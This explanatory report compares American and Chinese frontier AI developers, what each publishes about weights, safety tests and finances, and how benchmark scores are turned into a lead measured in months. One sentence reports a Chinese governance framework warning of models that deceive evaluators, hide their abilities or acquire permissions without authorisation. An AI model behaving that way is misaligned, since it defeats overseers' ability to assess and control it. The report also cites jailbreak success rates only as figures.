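# How frontier AI in the United States compares with China and other countries, and how much outsiders can know

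## Who builds frontier AI, and why most public knowledge of it comes from American companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. As of December 2026, a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models that the public can use. Chinese companies build the nearest rivals, and developers in other countries are further behind. People in Washington cite the size of the American lead when they argue about how tightly to restrict chip exports to China and how far the United States could safely slow its own AI development. Outsiders have to judge that lead from what the companies, their staff and a few testers choose to publish.

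A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or an approved host. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers tuned in training, also called weights) anyone can download, so that they can run and modify the model. Chinese companies and newspapers often call these models "open source". The state newspaper People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. An internal model is one that a developer has trained and may be using but has not released.

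A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. In a held-out benchmark, the tester keeps the tasks private so that no model can have trained on them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a standard technique, but in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Beijing called such accusations unfounded.

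Frontier status does not last long. The same Korea Times article reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from third in the world on one widely cited ranking in July 2026 to ninth by September, after newer American models came out. Definitions of a frontier model also differ. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its public model database uses training compute rather than ability, and counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by that measure when it came out.

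### The developers

In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the frontier, according to Mehran Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, now the AI arm of SpaceX, are behind them. China has dozens of companies with their own model families. Besides those in the table below, Gul names Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan. More companies keep joining them, and The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared the latest three to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash each deciding to build a large language model from scratch.

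Most of the models in the table appear in a ranking for 23–29 November 2026 that the Chinese technology site IT之家 published as *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The ranking comes from Arena, an American site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Developer | Country | What it is | Leading public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | AI company | Claude Fable 5.2 |
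| OpenAI | United States | AI company | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | United States | Technology company | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Meta | United States | Social media company | Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI | United States | AI arm of SpaceX | Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Beijing start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | Start-up that grew out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Spin-off from Tsinghua University | GLM-5.4 |
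| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud company | Qwen4-Max |
| Tencent | China | Owner of WeChat | Hy4 |
| ByteDance | China | Company behind TikTok | Seed language models, Seedance for video |
| MiniMax | China | Start-up listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax M4 |
| Meituan | China | Food-delivery company | LongCat 2.0 |
| Xiaomi | China | Maker of phones and appliances | MiMo series |

Which Chinese model is strongest depends on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro tie at 47 points on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 has 65. On one coding benchmark within that index, M4 scores 33%, GLM-5.4 28%, Qwen4-Max 26% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25%. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Kimi leads M4, 68% to 56%.

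American companies mostly build closed models and Chinese companies mostly build open ones, though this is less true than it was. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but MiniMax had published no downloadable version of M4 at its launch, and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page lists it as proprietary. Alibaba promised in August to open the weights of its top model for the first time. Three months later it released a preview of that model's successor by subscription only and announced no plan to open it, as the Korean outlet OhmyNews reported in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

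### How the news travels

People who follow AI in English hear mostly about a few companies in and around San Francisco. The news reaches them through company announcements, staff posts and interviews, English-language journalists and evaluators, and stock-market filings. The launch of MiniMax M4 on 3 December 2026 appeared in nearly all of these channels within four days, so it is a convenient case to compare with an American one.

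The public first learns about a new model from its developer's announcement, in which the developer chooses the tests and the rivals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists and puts it 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Some of the results come from GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI benchmark that outsiders cannot rerun. The Chinese company MiniMax also published its announcement in English, and it disclosed M4's size, which the leading American companies now withhold for their models. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token (a fragment of text). MiniMax also chose a flattering comparison, saying that in certain tests M4 on Huawei chips delivered three times the performance of a Kimi model on Nvidia processors with more memory and computing capacity.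 The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, in *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026), pointed out that the comparison mixes different models and configurations, so it does not show that the Chinese chips are better in general.

MiniMax's staff added information that the M4 announcement left out. Two days after the launch, the company's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, said that a successor, M4.1, was already in development. He promised that it would narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, but not that it would beat it. The next day, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 50 out of 100 at an event in Shanghai and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*. Remarks like these are often the best evidence of what a company thinks of its own position, and American companies produce far more of them in English, partly because they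 have more staff. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Even if DeepSeek's employees talked as freely as Anthropic's, they would make far fewer remarks in total.

Evaluators turn the announcements into numbers that readers can compare. Artificial Analysis (2026) built the current version of its index from nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the index. The choice of benchmarks can change the results considerably. When the firm moved to this version in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

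Filings are the slowest source of information but the hardest to distort, because a listed company answers to a regulator for what it reports. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares rose by more than 40% at one point on the day after M4 appeared. Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish their announcements in both English and Chinese, which helps foreign readers. DeepSeek is private, and reports of even the size of its funding round rely on unnamed sources. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Tony Peng, October 2026) cites one report of at least $12 billion, another of as much as $15 billion, and Chinese outlets that put the round at about 100 billion yuan, close to the higher figure.

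### Whether Silicon Valley really dominates

Public knowledge is hard to measure directly, but news coverage gives some evidence of where Chinese readers get their information about Chinese models. On 5 December the news portal 凤凰网 ran the headline *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) ("MiniMax M4 receives 47 points from Artificial Analysis; next-generation M4.1 already in development"). IT之家 likewise relays Arena's table. Both Chinese outlets rely on English-language evaluators, as English speakers do.

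Other evidence points the opposite way. In the first full week of October, a quiet one because of a national holiday, Peng tracked 132 stories about Chinese AI, and 64 of them were in English. That split reflects the sources he follows and doesn't measure the depth of coverage, but it shows that a steady supply of news about Chinese AI reaches English readers. Research crosses the language barrier too. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), attributes 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 to China, up from 33 in 2021.

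Outsiders can learn more about the inside of a modern large model from a Chinese one with published weights than from the leading American ones, so the claim that most public knowledge comes from American companies is nearly backwards on how models are built. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Silicon Valley gets most of the attention and English-language testers do most of the scoring, but this doesn't mean the American models are well understood.

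### What an English-only reader misses

Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that platforms such as WeChat and the social network Rednote are closed to outside crawlers. She is discussing training data, but the same barriers limit foreign search engines and the journalists who rely on them. As a result, much of what Chinese engineers and executives say to one another never appears in an English search.

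Some of it would be useful. Tencent acknowledges in its documents for Hy4 that the model still trails the frontier in research-level mathematics and long coding tasks, which OhmyNews reported in Korean. In late November, the state-owned operator China Telecom livestreamed the control screens of a training run for three days, showing the status of more than 8,000 Huawei chips. The livestream was reported in English by Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in showing that Chinese chips are good enough.

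Few people bring this material to English readers. Much of it comes through newsletters such as ChinaTalk and Peng's Recode China AI, the English editions of the state press, and reporters elsewhere in Asia. Peng says an AI agent compiles and drafts most of his weekly digest, which he then checks and edits. All of these intermediaries choose what to include, and someone who reads only English can't easily tell what they left out.

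The filter sometimes makes China look weaker than it is. Gul observes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it upset American stock markets in early 2025. The filter can also make China look stronger. Qian argues that Americans often overrate Chinese AI because they take ambitions in government documents for achievements and single examples for the whole landscape. Her best example is talent. The press likes stories of star researchers returning to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

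### Counting notable models

The most quoted count of notable AI models comes from Stanford HAI. For 2025, it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

Stanford did not draw up the list. Epoch AI did, by hand, and Stanford HAI warn that it is not a census. The rule is in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page. A model must first have reliable documentation, involve learning and have actually gone through training. It then counts as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

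- more than 5,000 citations (another page of Epoch AI still gives the figure as 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or other convincing evidence that it was the best at some task of real interest;
- historical significance equal to these;
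- the judgement of Epoch's staff that it is at least as notable as the rest.

The rule doesn't mention countries, but several of its conditions favour developers that are ahead or well known. A developer that is slightly behind on every task can't qualify by having the best model of its time. The cost threshold rises with the most anyone has spent on a model. Once someone has spent $500 million, others must spend $5 million to qualify on cost, so a good model that was cheap to train can miss the threshold. A model can qualify on user numbers only if someone publishes them. Epoch's staff also have to hear of a model, and they find new ones by watching news coverage, benchmarks and releases from what Epoch AI call "key AI labs". They add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can wait for months. If most of the coverage they watch is in English, the count will partly reflect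 what the English-language press chooses to cover.

The delay in adding models may have a large effect on the counts. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but Stanford HAI say the number of new models fell in every major region. Both can be true only if 15 was the figure in the previous year's edition and Epoch has since added enough Chinese models from 2024 to bring that year's total above 30. China's 2024 count would then have more than doubled after it was first published. The 2025 figures come from a snapshot taken on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the year ended, so China's 30 is probably too low as well. The American count of 50 may also rise, but there is no reason to expect the two to rise in proportion.

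The total also depends on how companies release models. OpenAI alone accounts for 19 of the notable models of 2025, nearly two-thirds as many as all of China. Alibaba has 11, Anthropic 7 and DeepSeek 4. Tencent had at most one, since it is not among the twenty organisations in Stanford's chart. A model counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries.

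By the end of October 2026, Chinese authorities had registered 1,245 generative AI services, 12% more than two months earlier, according to ABC Color. That is about forty times the number of notable Chinese models for 2025, but it is a count of products rather than models, and many products can run on the same model.

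## Collecting what developers in each country publish

As of December 2026, Chinese developers still generally publish weights and technical reports but few safety results, while American developers generally publish long system cards (reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks) but keep weights and architecture secret. This common summary describes some companies poorly, and the part about Chinese weights is becoming less true.

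| What outsiders want to know | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secret, apart from a few models | Public for most models, but not for some of the newest |
| Architecture and size | Secret | Usually in a technical report, and visible in the weights |
| Training data | Very little | Very little |
| Training compute | Very little | Sometimes enough detail for an estimate |
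| Safety tests | System cards for major launches | Rarely a specific result |
| Finances | Accounts from listed companies | Accounts from listed companies, but not from DeepSeek |
| Use of AI in their own research | Some company estimates | Mostly remarks by staff |

### Weights, architecture and training

Weights are the most useful thing a developer can publish, because anyone who has them can count the parameters, see how the layers fit together and run the model on tests the developer did not choose. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes nearly all of that year's notable Chinese models as open, and reports that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credit DeepSeek's example. American developers release much less, though one major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

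Luong writes in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that most Chinese labs publish source code as well as weights. This code is normally for running the model. Chinese developers generally keep their training code, training data and data-preparation software private (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

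American and Chinese developers differ less in what they publish about data and compute than is often claimed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Thirty-four of the questions concern the inputs to a model, such as data, computing and labour, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 on these. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. A reader of a launch announcement from either country therefore can't rule out that some of the test questions were in the model's training data.

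Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if its technical report gives the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. If the report gives a cost instead, readers need to know what that cost includes. DeepSeek said that training the model that made it famous cost about $6 million, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. But DeepSeek's figure covered a final training run and left out the earlier experiments, which can cost far more. Wan and colleagues score disclosure of final-run compute and experimental compute separately, so a company can get credit for disclosing one without the other.

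### Safety tests

In October 2026, the press reported that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, had tried to count the safety results that Chinese developers publish. SemiAnalysis listed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which draws on Reuters, 31 releases had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine, or 1.1% of all releases, had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information that fell short of a result.

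Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) ("A disclosure gap in AI safety tests in China") describes the method in more detail. The 857 models include 741 for products and 116 for research. For each, SemiAnalysis recorded the date it became public, its licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A disclosure counted if it gave a number or a substantive finding on harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). General assurances did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them in tests and manages risks internally, but the document gives no result that a reader can connect to a particular release.

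SemiAnalysis reached 3.6% by counting each size and version separately, without applying a flagship's result to smaller models, so a developer that released a model in ten sizes and tested only the largest would score 10%. Companies also divide their models into versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against ranking them by percentage. The count starts before ChatGPT's release, when few developers anywhere published such results. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety reports for only some of their major launches, so an American figure calculated by the same rules would also fall well short of 100%, though it would probably be higher than 3.6%.

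Comparing flagship models is fairer and shows a clear difference. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The leading American companies' system cards usually cover all three in some form.

Developers may run tests without publishing the results, and in China there is good reason to think many results go to the government instead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in *China's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Chinese developers have to run a battery of tests and submit the results to regulators. The companies spend the overwhelming majority of that effort on political and social content, to make sure the models comply with censorship. Chinese officials therefore know more about these models than the public does, but perhaps not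 much more about whether the models could help someone write malware.

State-linked bodies test for other dangers. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT put one model in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk, which leaves two above medium. CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models, so outsiders can't match a bad result to its developer. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was more open, publishing a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. According to the newsletter Import AI, the findings were similar to those of Western labs. China also has a self-described counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers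 Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, as of June 2025, its main job was to represent China abroad and it did not seem set up to test models.

Chinese officials are familiar with the subject too. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published on 14 September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire permissions without authorisation. According to SemiAnalysis, the framework places no mandatory duties on developers based on a model's capabilities, and China's binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users. California, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model, so the law requires some of what American developers publish about safety.

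Chinese researchers, as distinct from the companies' product teams, publish a good deal on safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a database by the consultancy Concordia showing that Chinese output grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Few foreigners seem to notice this work, and the same article says that no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's top university.

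Some unflattering results are public but hard to find. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports a figure from deep in DeepSeek's technical papers, which showed that jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as against equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing the number, but someone who read only the launch announcement would have missed it.

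American system cards are longer and easier to find, but developers write them about their own models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that the public depends on "a private company grading its own homework". Wan and colleagues make a similar criticism in more detail. They say companies run many evaluations but explain little about their methods and rarely give outsiders enough information to repeat them. A system card is good evidence of which dangers a developer looked for, but weaker evidence that the model is safe.

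### How transparency indexes score the two countries

The index by Wan and colleagues does not show that Chinese developers are much more open overall. DeepSeek and Alibaba, together with Meta, averaged 30 out of 100. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI come out at about 40, based on the published averages, and xAI got 14. American companies did slightly better than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about usage policies and other matters that arise after release.

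The scoring explains much of this. Publishing weights, the largest disclosure DeepSeek and Alibaba make, earns one point out of 100. Describing the architecture can earn two more. Someone who wants to study how a model works would give these disclosures far more points, and someone who wants to know how a company handles misuse might give them fewer. The index is a sound record of which questions each company answers, but its total score doesn't measure how much outsiders can learn about a model.

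The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its total. Six American companies and AI21 Labs of Israel prepared their own reports for the index. Researchers had to collect the information on Alibaba and DeepSeek themselves, as they did for Anthropic. Zhipu never replied to the invitation, and Baidu declined. When companies responded to their draft scores, the average rose by almost 10 points, about the same as the gap between the American and Chinese groups.

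The researchers also had an AI agent search for the same information. Out of 100 questions about Alibaba, the agent found material on 16 that the human team had missed, and the team found material on 16 that the agent had missed. Even a team with a Chinese speaker and weeks to search missed information, so a casual reader who finds nothing about a Chinese model can conclude very little from that. Some of SemiAnalysis' 813 blanks may also be oversights.

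The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but we can't infer much from the size of the drop about how much more secretive any one company became. Wan and colleagues made the test harder, with 55 new questions out of 100 and only nine unchanged, and half as many companies submitted reports as the year before. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which reports these averages, takes the drop as a decline in disclosure, and part of it surely is.

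The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, grades nine companies on safety rather than disclosure, though its panel relies on public information and a survey. In the mid-2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai took fifth, sixth and eighth place between them, with xAI seventh and France's Mistral last. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* contradicts itself on which of the three was eighth. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all ignored the survey, so outsiders can't easily tell whether their low grades reflect poor safety work or a refusal to describe it.

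### Sources beyond the launch documents

Technical reports are the best source on how a Chinese model works, because a reader with the weights can check much of what the developer writes about the architecture. The reader still has to take the developer's word on cost, data and failed experiments.

Z.ai and MiniMax have had to reveal more about their business than most start-ups because they listed in Hong Kong. A company that lists there publishes a prospectus with audited accounts, research spending and a long description of its risks, and then reports regularly. These documents can show whether a company earns enough to pay for its next model and how fast it is using up its cash. They can't show how good its models are, and an annual computing bill doesn't reveal how much of the money went on one training run. American securities filings, which Anthropic has had to make since it went public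 in November 2026, have the same strengths and gaps. Large companies such as Alphabet, Alibaba and Tencent also publish accounts, but readers can't separate the cost of a single model from the companies' other spending.

People can at least use such figures to compare the scale of the two industries. 80,000 Hours puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic make. Some of the companies publish no audited accounts, so any such total has to mix audited figures with estimates. Even if the estimates were off by a factor of two, the six Chinese companies would still earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

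Interviews in Chinese are a good source on what a company is aiming for and what is holding it back. ChinaTalk published a translation of an interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. But executives choose what to say, and interviewers can rarely check it. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory publishes short English summaries of articles from the wider Chinese technology press, such as those in *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). The summaries are useful for finding articles but too short to replace them.

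China also keeps a public register of generative algorithms. A researcher quoted in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* says it would be remarkable to have a definitive list like this for the United States. The register lists services and who runs them, but not how good they are, and companies don't have to register models they use only internally.

Almost no documents cover how much Chinese developers use AI to build AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published estimates of how much of their own research their models do. For China, the best evidence is often what visitors see. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes meeting engineers who were building their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, although it is blocked in China. These were only a handful of people at labs that agreed to a visit, but their use of Claude Code would be hard to learn about from any official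 publication.

### What is closing

Chinese openness was largely the companies' own choice, and they could reverse it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace it to late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came within two months of each other and Chinese labs hurried to build their own language models. Open weights then won them a very large following. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. But a company can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download, which 80,000 Hours gives as one reason Chinese developers earn so little.

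Alibaba has begun closing its models, although it has the most to lose from doing so. Its latest flagship is available only by subscription. Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 used a third label, besides "open" and "closed", for models whose developers had promised weights but not yet released them. An earlier sign came in April, when the automated news digest Observatory Agent Phenomenology carried a headline about Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, going proprietary while Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 openly. An automated digest's headline is weak evidence about Zhipu, but it is consistent with what Alibaba did later.

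Licences have tightened too. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reported that they were becoming more generous at the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026, some Chinese releases came with limits tied to the user's revenue, and Forkast raised the possibility that developers would turn to smaller models instead. Revenue limits matter to businesses but hardly affect researchers, who can still download the model and examine it. Researchers lose much more when the weights are closed. If Chinese developers stop publishing weights without starting to publish system cards, outsiders will know less about the best Chinese models than about the best American ones.

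The government may speed this up. ChinaTalk's essay *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft covers the weights, unpublished source code and training methods of any large model that meets one of these conditions:

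- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by then;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a mainstream evaluation, whether for overall performance, a special skill, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The ministry exempted technology that is already public through open weights or published papers. This protects past releases but does much less for models whose weights have not yet been published, and ChinaTalk says this gives companies a reason to release models before the rule is final. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) adds that open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and that the draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. So a developer could sell access to a closed model abroad without a licence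 but might need one to publish the same model's weights. If the final rule keeps this difference, it will give companies another small reason to keep their models closed.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open-source releases. MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3 are both well above the size threshold, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3's successor in November.

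Personal contact has also become harder. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Researchers who stay at home give fewer talks abroad and have fewer informal conversations in which foreigners can learn what a lab is working on. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on their own visits to China for this kind of information.

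It is uncertain how far Chinese companies will go in closing their models. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted in July 2026 that they would stop releasing frontier weights "rather soon", because models that are good at hacking would endanger China too. Five months later, Moonshot has not stopped. DeepSeek intends to stay open, according to interviews for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argues that open weights have also become part of China's foreign policy, but she thinks a major security incident could reverse that. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects that Beijing would then close itself off rather than share what had happened.

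## Turning test scores into a lead measured in months

People who put the American lead in months usually mean the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. It depends only on models that already exist. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. This is a forecast, so it also depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development. The two gaps can be very different if the leader has just made a large jump. The follower might then be only three months behind looking back and still need a year to catch up.

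Even the backward-looking gap involves some choices, because new models come out every few weeks or months and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The pseudonymous Substack writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this:

- Count from the next model above, meaning the first American model that scored higher than the Chinese one. This underestimates the gap, because American developers probably passed the Chinese model's level some time before that release.
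- Count from the next model below, meaning the last leading American model that scored lower. This overestimates the gap.
- Fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines.

scaling01 prefers trend lines, which treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing. But a trend line can hide a real breakthrough, and the answer depends on the type of curve.

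The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a country releases its best model yet, then grows by a day every day until that country releases a better one. A figure from a launch day will therefore usually be lower than an average over a year.

### Item response theory

Dating a model's ability in this way requires a scale that covers several generations of models. A single benchmark is not enough because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to full marks. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of results.

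CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version to compare American and Chinese models:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%, and it approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. A task gets a high difficulty if only able models solve it, and a model gets a high ability if it solves difficult tasks.

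In this formula, a given advantage in ability multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports abilities on the Elo scale, also used in chess, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Under this formula, the 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high.

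Suppose GPT-5.5 solves a certain task 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are a fourteenth of that, about 0.64 to 1, so it solves the task about 39% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek succeeds 88% of the time. On a harder one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek succeeds 7% of the time. The difference in ability is the same in all three cases, but the difference in success rates ranges from 11 to 51 percentage points. The apparent size of a lead in percentage points therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is.

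The factor of fourteen could be as low as about 11 or as high as about 18, because CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points on each score. The formula also treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither ability well. The result therefore depends on which subjects the tester includes. CAISI included five and weighted them equally.

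Test scores don't measure time, so CAISI had to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro's score with those of earlier American models to estimate that it was about eight months behind.

### What the three best-known scoreboards reward

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for general capability. It uses a similar formula, but treats a whole benchmark as one question that a model can get partly right. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI also publishes curves that show the expected result on each benchmark for a given ECI score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

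The ECI gives higher scores to models that do well across many benchmarks, especially hard ones, and it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Its main weakness for comparing countries is that it relies on public benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public ones. If so, the ECI makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

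Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index by hand. Four tests count for 15% each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*:

- AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of source files.
- FrontierCode 2.0 asks for changes to real software, and grades whether they are good enough for a maintainer to accept.
- Terminal-Bench-Science sets scientific work in a computer terminal.
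- AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, with a third of its weight for not guessing when the model doesn't know.

The index rewards models that can do professional work in English. Some of that work has no single right answer, so AI models judge it. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare pairs of submissions to produce an Elo rating, and a 200-point advantage in that rating adds 1.5 points to the index. All the judges are American models, which would lower Chinese models' ratings if AI judges score work like their own more highly. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three partly to reduce favouritism towards a judge's own model family, but this doesn't rule out a bias that all three share.

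scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. In the version that applied in July 2026, coding and agentic tasks (tasks that a model works through in many steps using tools) made up 58% of the weight, and the index made no allowance for how hard each benchmark was. This is a fair criticism, though the ECI doesn't escape human choices either. It can only include benchmarks that someone decided to build and run, and if most of them test coding, a good coding model will do well.

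Developers also have a strong incentive to tune their models to the Artificial Analysis index. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that a high score very directly affects share prices and helps developers raise capital. It describes mild tuning of this kind as standard practice in much of the industry and says that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they lag.

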